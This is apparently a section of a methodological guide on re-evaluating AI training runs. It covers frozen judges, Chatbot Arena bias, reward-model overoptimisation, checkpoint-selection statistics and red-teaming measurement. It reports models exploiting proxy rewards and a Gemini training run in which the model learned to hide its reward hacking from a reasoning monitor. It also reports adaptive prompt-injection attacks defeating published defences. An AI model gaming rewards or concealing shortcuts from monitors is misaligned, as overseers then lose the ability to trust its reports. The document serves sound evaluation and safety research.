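The average self-reward is the negative of the model's entropy, a measure of how much its answers vary, so it rises whenever the model becomes more certain. Suppose training raises the model's probability of answering A from 60% to 84% and lowers its probability of answering B from 40% to 16%. Accuracy rises if A is correct and falls if B is correct, but the logged reward rises equally either way. Whether self-rewarding helps on a given question therefore depends on whether the model already favours the right answer.

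*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of reasoning instead of whole answers. It also describes a method in which the model evaluates its own judgments. This may produce a better judge, but every level of the evaluation still changes as the model changes. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that using one model for both writing and judging makes it hard to ensure accurate rewards.

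Rewards from a frozen judge can still become incomparable if the questions change. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used a fixed reward model but let the training prompts evolve. Their system samples several answers to each prompt, compares the best reward with the average or the worst, and writes variations on the prompts where the gap is large. Prompts that the model always answers equally well become less common, so the average reward may fall even as the model improves. Ye and colleagues therefore tested their models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts. Evolving the prompts raised the win rate there from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another.

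### Hosted judges

Outside judges can change too. Yuan and colleagues identify their judge only as "GPT-4", which OpenAI has offered in several versions. Two of those versions appear as contestants in their AlpacaEval results, where the March 2023 version had a win rate of 22.07% and the June 2023 version 15.76%. That drop of 6.3 percentage points is larger than the gain from either round of self-rewarding. It measures how the versions answer questions rather than how they judge answers, but it still makes "GPT-4" an incomplete description of the judge.

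If a company updates a hosted judge between two evaluations, any resulting difference in scores looks like a change in the model under test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity in one experiment by naming a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, as the judge. But a dated version is available only while the company hosts it.

### Chatbot Arena's changing pool

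Singh and colleagues mainly studied Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry rating to all the votes. A model's rating therefore depends on the models it was compared with, the prompts visitors chose and the voters' tastes.

Judges, reward models and rating pools can all change over time. On Chatbot Arena, for example, Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The pool of models changes too. The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, without any notice. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open-weight models.

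Retiring a model does little harm unless voters' requests change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four imaginary models and 2,000 votes, mostly on one kind of task in the first half and mostly on another in the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. If the two tasks were equally common, B would win 55% of their matches, a lead of about 35 Elo points. If D retired before the votes shifted to the second task, B's win rate against D would stay at 90%, a lead of 382 points.

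In the simulation, retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four models. D and A ranked lower than with the full set of votes, and B and C ranked higher. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted the real one.

The ratings also need enough matches to link the models. If the pool split into two groups with no matches between them, adding 100 points to everyone in one group would not change any prediction. Rewards from separately trained reward models are incomparable for the same reason. In a second simulation, with seven models and few links between them, four of the seven were ranked in the wrong place. Singh and colleagues warn that retiring models could break up the Arena's network of matches in this way, but they do not show that it has happened.

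### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that some companies could test several versions of a model privately on the leaderboard and publish only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

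The best of several Arena scores is too high on average, like the best of many noisy checkpoint scores. Singh and colleagues showed this noise by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

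The size of the bias is less clear. The paper puts the simulated gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. If the margins for the identical copies are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 10 equally good versions would then score about 17 points too high on average by chance, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between the versions, at least in how much the Arena's voters like them.

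LMArena's operators disputed the study. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they maintained that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because the published model keeps collecting new votes. They promised to state that all providers may test several versions and to mark retired models. They would also label a model's published score "provisional" until it had collected another 2,000 votes after release if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. According to The Decoder, they also rejected the claim that submitting more versions automatically brings an advantage.

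The operators are right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but how quickly depends on how the site treats the old ones. Suppose a company picked a model based on 2,000 votes that overstated its rating by 17 points. If the site gives old and new votes equal weight, the excess falls to about 8.5 points after 2,000 new votes and 3.4 points after 8,000. If it discards the old votes, the bias disappears at once.

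New votes do not remove the advantage of testing more versions. A company that can test 27 and publish the voters' favourite is likely to do better than an equally skilled company that can test only one. The operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this skips over the main problem, because companies can still use the site to pick their best-scoring version and leave the other scores unpublished.

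Companies can also train on what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data coming from the Arena. On the Arena-Hard prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. All three copies had the same judge and test prompts, so the gain on Arena-Hard was not a scoring artefact, but it was limited to one kind of prompt and did not carry over to general knowledge.

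### Over-optimisation against a frozen reward model

If the judge is frozen, a change in score comes from the model, but the score does not show whether the model improved at the task or learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed an experiment that could tell the two apart. Human labels would have been too expensive for the many checkpoints they wanted to test, so they let one reward model, the "gold standard", play the part of the human raters. They then did the following:

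1. The gold model labelled pairs of answers.
2. A second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels.
3. A language model trained to earn high rewards from the frozen proxy, or the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one that the proxy rated highest.
4. The gold model scored the resulting answers, and the researchers compared its scores with the proxy's.

At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the gold score peaked and fell, leaving a growing gap between the reward that the proxy predicted and the reward that the model really earned. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

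R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score starts at 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score is back to 0 at d = e^(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.7 times as far out.

For example, if α is 1.5 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 3.7 when the divergence is about 55. It falls back to 0 at a divergence of about 403, where the model is no better than before training. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would have no reason to stop at 55.

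These experiments also tested a standard safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the starting model. At a given divergence from that model, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

Because the gold model was a neural network, the experiment could not show how quickly real human approval would fall. Later work found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the same formula fitted them well. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws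 for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without deriving a law for its effect. Such a law would help developers judge how far a model can safely move from its starting point, given the amount of preference data used to train its reward model.

### A penalty that reached the model's written reasoning

Google reported a clear case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which covers its safety work on the new model. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this as a small run that was "not part of any production model".

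*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from the report. During training, words associated with reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts that the developers did not intend) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

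Anyone tracking the run by counting those words would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Keeping the word list fixed would not have prevented this error, because training changed how often the model mentioned what it was doing.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there would have been 126 by the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% fall in telltale vocabulary would then exaggerate even the decline in open shortcuts, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but used fewer of those words.

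Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout training, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Two runs, one of them small, are not enough to predict how large the effect would be in another model.

The researchers could detect the problem because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Examining solutions is only a partial check, since it reveals features that tend to accompany reward hacking rather than the hacking itself. If developers penalised those features in training, a model might learn to avoid them and keep taking other kinds of shortcuts.

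## How to re-evaluate after training

Re-evaluation after training can correct most of the distortions in the earlier cases, but a team has to prepare for it before the run begins. This means arranging to save the checkpoints it will score later and to keep the test goals out of the attacker's training.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the claim, including the measure, the checkpoints and the reference it depends on.
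2. Save checkpoints of everything that learns during the run, including opponents and judges.
3. Split the data into three parts: one for training, one for choosing settings and checkpoints, and one for the final test.
4. Freeze the opponents and judges for the final test. Record their versions, the prompts, the sampling settings and the number of attempts.
5. Score the first and last checkpoints on the same test items.
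6. Score the same outputs again with a judge that played no part in training.
7. Report one interval for the choice of test items and another for differences between training runs.

The team first decides what it wants to claim, because the claim determines what it has to keep. For example, to measure how much its attacker learned, the team needs a saved copy of at least one defender.

The split is useful only if the team runs the final test, which Tava did not do. Holding out whole datasets or domains, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, is safer than splitting at random, because a random split can put two versions of the same attack on opposite sides of the split.

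Faults in the test software can also distort a score. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes how language model agents built a simulator of the eight-player card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds and trained a program to play it. A search method seemed to raise the program's rate of first places by 23.6 percentage points. The search tried out moves in copies of the current game, and each copy included the state of the random number generator, so the program could see which cards would come next. When each copy used fresh random numbers, the change was −0.65 points, with a margin of 1.14.

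The project's rules allow comparisons only within one version of the simulator, so the agents measured progress by re-scoring all 23 released versions of the program on a single build of the simulator, against fixed opponents, with three random seeds not used in selection. Each version played 24,576 games. The first-place rate rose from 1.9% for the first version to 41.5% for the last.

### One frozen reference or a cross-play matrix

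Many claims need only one frozen reference, and a full cross-play matrix is necessary only for claims about the whole course of a run:

| Claim | Matches to play |
|---|---|
| The attacker got better at beating the original defender | First and last attacker against the first defender |
| The defender got better at resisting a particular attacker | First and last defender against that attacker |
| The training score changed because of one side more than the other | All four pairings of the first and last versions |
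| Both sides kept improving and did not go round in circles | Every saved attacker against every saved defender |
| The defender resists attackers it has never met | Newly trained attackers against the last defender |

A full matrix with k checkpoints on each side takes k² matches. With 20 checkpoints per side and 385 attempts per match, that is 400 matches, or 154,000 attempts. Scoring the same 20 attackers against one frozen defender takes 7,700 attempts. In a symmetric game, where each match gives a result for both players, the matrix needs k(k − 1)/2 matches, or 190 for 20 checkpoints.

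A team can reduce the total number of attempts in two ways. It can test only five checkpoints per side, which takes 25 matches, but it may then miss a cycle shorter than the gap between checkpoints. Or it can keep all 20 checkpoints and make only 40 attempts per match, for 16,000 in total. A single cell then has a margin of error of about 15 points, but each attacker's average over all the defenders is more precise because it uses 800 attempts.

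### How choosing a checkpoint inflates its score

A checkpoint's measured score is partly luck, and the checkpoint with the highest score has usually had good luck. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score on n independent items is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true success rate p is 50% and it is tested on 26 items (the number of development goals in Tava's study), the standard error is √(0.25/26), or about 10 percentage points. Suppose a team tests 20 such checkpoints, each on its own 26 items, and reports the best score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will average about 68%, which is 18 points too high.

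The excess is smaller in most real comparisons because teams usually test all the checkpoints on the same items. An easy set of items then raises every score without favoring any one checkpoint. If the checkpoints' results on an item have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about 13 points. Real differences in quality shrink it further, because the highest score then more often belongs to a better model.

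*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of programs that choose machine learning models automatically, measured a bias of 0.27 points, while a common formula for the bias, SE × √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gave 1.30. The difference is partly because the study compared the top scorer with a candidate that was already well chosen, not with an average one. The formula also overestimates the bias when there are few candidates. For the 20 checkpoints above, it gives 24 points instead of 18.

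Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias in 75 runs that trained language models on example answers. They split the test items in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for selection, but only 0.05 points better on the other half.

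Choosing a checkpoint with separate data avoids the bias but may not find a better model. In 60 of the runs on mathematics, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their accuracy on about 300 validation examples. The chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by 0.01 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by validation loss did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. A team that reports its last checkpoint therefore loses little in this kind of training. Co-training is less predictable, and there is more reason to choose an earlier checkpoint when a run collapses near the end.

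Bias builds up when a team reuses the same items for many decisions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. They also tested GEPA, a published method for improving instructions, on a program that was already good. With 16 questions, GEPA's own scores showed gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

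Hu and Tang propose scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. In the runs with 16 questions, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error can still hide a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred questions to detect. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve the final results.

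The Hearthstone project had the same bias. Its best snapshots gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to select them, but on unseen seeds the change was −0.7. A drop that small may be noise, but the apparent gain disappeared. Ma and Wang report that the project then required every version to be re-checked on unseen seeds before release.

### How many items and runs a test needs

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The interval is widest when the true rate is 50%, so for a margin of ±5 points a team needs

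n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 385 items

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many:

| Items | 95% margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 26 | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 1,068 | ±3 points |
| 9,604 | ±1 point |

These margins apply to one checkpoint's score. The difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 385 items has a margin of about ±7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends testing both on the same items and analysing the difference item by item. The standard error is then √((q − Δ²)/n), where q is the share of items on which the outcomes differ, Δ is the difference in success rate, and n is the number of items. If an attacker's success rate rises from 45% to 55% and the outcome changes on 20% of the items, the margin for 385 items is about ±4 points.

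Adding items makes a score more precise than repeating the same items does. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 100%. Two attempts per item reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts reduces it by more than two thirds. Ten attempts at each of 100 goals give 100 independent groups of results, not 1,000 independent results. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

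*evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates paired and grouped intervals, and notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Teams can check for this with a null test, in which they score one checkpoint twice and compare the results as if they came from two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. It also cites Messing's finding that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

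The normal approximation behind these intervals fails for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred items and finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the test items, also perform poorly. If an attacker succeeds at all 26 goals, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 87% to 100%.

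Intervals computed over test items apply only to the model tested. A claim about a training method also has to account for differences between training runs. Tava's three final attackers succeeded in 71% of first attempts on average, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for the method's average is about 42% to 100%.

### Scoring with an unseen judge

In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia tested a red-teaming model on new goals, using judges it had not trained against (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*). They had trained the model, which has 8 billion parameters, to write attacks for any goal described in ordinary language. During training, a language model judged the attacks using written criteria for each goal. For the new goals, the final test used detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. These detectors mostly check responses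 with programmed rules.

| Test | Judge | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training (1,000 held-out prompts) | Larger language model, same criteria as in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| New goals (29,400 prompts) | garak detectors | 20.87% | 29.35% |

Success rose by 51 points on the familiar goals but by less than 9 on the new ones. The goals and the judge both changed between the two tests, so the results do not show how much each change contributed to the smaller gain. Scoring the attacks on the familiar goals with garak's detectors as well would help separate the two effects. Those goals also came from garak, so suitable detectors probably exist.

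Padmakumar and colleagues chose the checkpoint in the table by its results on a separate validation set. Another checkpoint, trained against a different target, succeeded 37.8% of the time on the new goals. Making it the headline result because of that score would have meant using the final test to select a checkpoint.

A judge not used in training protects against training that exploits one judge's mistakes, but its verdicts still need checking. Programmed rules can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, or count an unusual refusal as a success. For some new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training because the attack prompts had drifted away from what the detector was designed to detect.

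The effect of such mistakes is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is then

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the first system scores 46% and the second 60%. For the first, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%.

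The same error can arise between two checkpoints of a single run, since training may push an attacker towards responses that the judge gets wrong. A team can correct for this by having people label a sample of outputs from each checkpoint, estimating the two rates and solving for α:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. The division also multiplies any error in the ASR, here by about 1.7, so a corrected score needs a wider interval.

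### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must do so accurately. Counting success in different ways violates the first condition, while judge errors and poorly chosen test prompts violate the second.

In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded at 89% of goals and an older one at 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each goal, and the older method had one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

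The number of attempts matters so much that simply repeating a request is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and collected 50 responses to each. They got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best method reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per goal. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is approximate.

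A team that logs the result of every attempt can calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts later. If c of n logged attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in ten attempts, the chance for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The formula does not apply to attackers that revise each attempt after seeing the previous response, because the order of their attempts matters. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the existing logs were not detailed enough to re-analyse.

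The test prompts also have to represent real violations. Ten of the same 160 requests were about political activities and were supposed to break OpenAI's rules, but on inspection only one clearly did. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. When a model answers the harmless ones, the attack success rate rises even though the model has broken no rule.

### Why a frozen set of attacks goes stale

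Freezing the attacks makes defenders comparable, but the test gets easier over time because developers learn which attacks it contains and train against similar ones, while real attackers develop new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

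Later work found smaller but still large gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences where fixed attacks had low success rates. The researchers tested 40 cases, chosen for each target model because they were vulnerable, so the result does not estimate the rate for the full benchmark.

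A low score on fixed attacks may not be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks for each defence, reports that its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Any defence added to that model would appear to work against that attack, so researchers also need to report results for the undefended model.

Fixed opponents in games have the same weakness. The tenth version of the Hearthstone program finished first in 24.2% of its test games, compared with 12.8% for the ninth. On the live ladder, against people, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The software connecting it to the game failed in 18 of those games, which explains part of the fall. Ma and Wang also attribute the fall to weak play early and midway through games, which the test had not revealed.

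One reply to this objection is to freeze the method of attack instead of the attacks themselves. The team fixes the attacker's starting model, training recipe, access to the defender, number of queries, computing budget and stopping rule. It then uses this same procedure to develop new attacks against each defender. When a better procedure becomes available, the team can run it on the old defenders too, so that a change in the attacker is not mistaken for a change in the defender.

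The results still depend on the attacker's skill, as estimates of exploitability in games do, and a single attack procedure may work better against some defences than others. Nasr and colleagues therefore picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and did not restrict computing power. This is a better way to show that a defence fails, but they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. A fixed procedure allows fairer comparisons but gives weaker evidence of safety, so a team that claims its defence is both safe and better than others needs both kinds of test.

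An adaptive attack may fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and describes an attempt to train an attacker against that defence. The attacker received no useful training signal, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Researchers can test an attacker by running the same procedure on a defender with a known weakness. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the new defence is only weak evidence of robustness.

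Adaptive attacks can succeed less often than fixed ones, as they did in a few of *AutoDojo*'s comparisons, mostly against weak defences. A real attacker could use the fixed attacks instead, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk.

### Agents that keep learning after deployment

Some systems have no final model to test. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that an agent should keep learning after deployment if it still receives a reliable reward and its environment is too complex to master in advance. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion tool that handles more than 400 million requests a day. It goes through a cycle of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours, so users would have a new version before a team finished a long evaluation of the old one.

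The critics' strongest argument is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes around a fixed policy, so its test results also go out of date. Both points support testing throughout deployment, whether or not the agent learns.

For agents that keep learning while in use, performance during learning is the result that matters, as Machado and colleagues argued for Atari. But it is still a score against a moving reference, since users, prices and competitors change. Switchback experiments address this by alternating between two policies in live use, so that both run under nearly the same conditions. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, used them to test a system that continually learns how to match drivers with riders. If one policy is a frozen copy of the agent, the difference in performance shows what the agent has gained by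 learning since the copy was made. Each period must be long enough to limit carry-over, because each match moves a driver and changes the options available to the next policy.

Rates measured in live use need to be reported with the counts behind them. After Cursor Tab started learning from its users, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. The main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions, which the acceptance rate alone would not show.

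Researchers who develop such agents in simulators usually tune an agent's settings over its whole simulated lifetime. This can also mislead them, because nobody could do the same for an agent in the real world. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, allow tuning only on the first k percent of the lifetime, then fix the settings and report performance over the whole lifetime across several runs. In one experiment, DQN agents had to catch falling objects while the game periodically scrambled part of what they saw. The agents lived for 10 million steps, and the researchers tuned them on the first 100,000. None of three ways of choosing the settings prevented performance from collapsing later, which a score taken at the end of tuning would not have shown.

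A lifetime average can also mislead if some failures are permanent. Two agents with the same policy may have very different averages if one breaks its equipment on the first day and the other never does. Behdin and colleagues suggest measures such as deviation regret, which judges an agent on the situations it actually meets.

Developers of a continually learning agent can report its performance over a stated period, including its worst drops and recovery times. For comparison, they can report the performance of a frozen copy over the same period. They can also run fixed safety tests on dated checkpoints at regular intervals and state what result would make them switch to a fallback policy.

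### A reporting template

The entries on the right are for an invented co-training run.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The attacker learned to beat the original defender more often |
| Measure | ASR by goals, one attempt per goal |
| Checkpoints | First and last attacker; no selection |
| Reference | First defender, frozen, with its prompt and sampling settings on file |
| Test items | 385 goals, unused in training and in all decisions about the run |
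| Result by the training judge | Rise from 20% to 80% |
| Result by an unseen judge | Rise from 18% to 69% |
| Judge errors | TPR and FPR for each checkpoint, from a sample labelled by people |
| Interval over items | Gain of 60 points, 95% interval 55 to 65 |
| Interval over runs | Gains of 52, 60 and 68 points in three runs, 95% interval 40 to 80 |
| Adaptive test | None, so no claim about the last defender's robustness |
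| Training-time score | 20% at the start and end, against the current defender; a diagnostic only |
| Logs | Every attempt, response and verdict |
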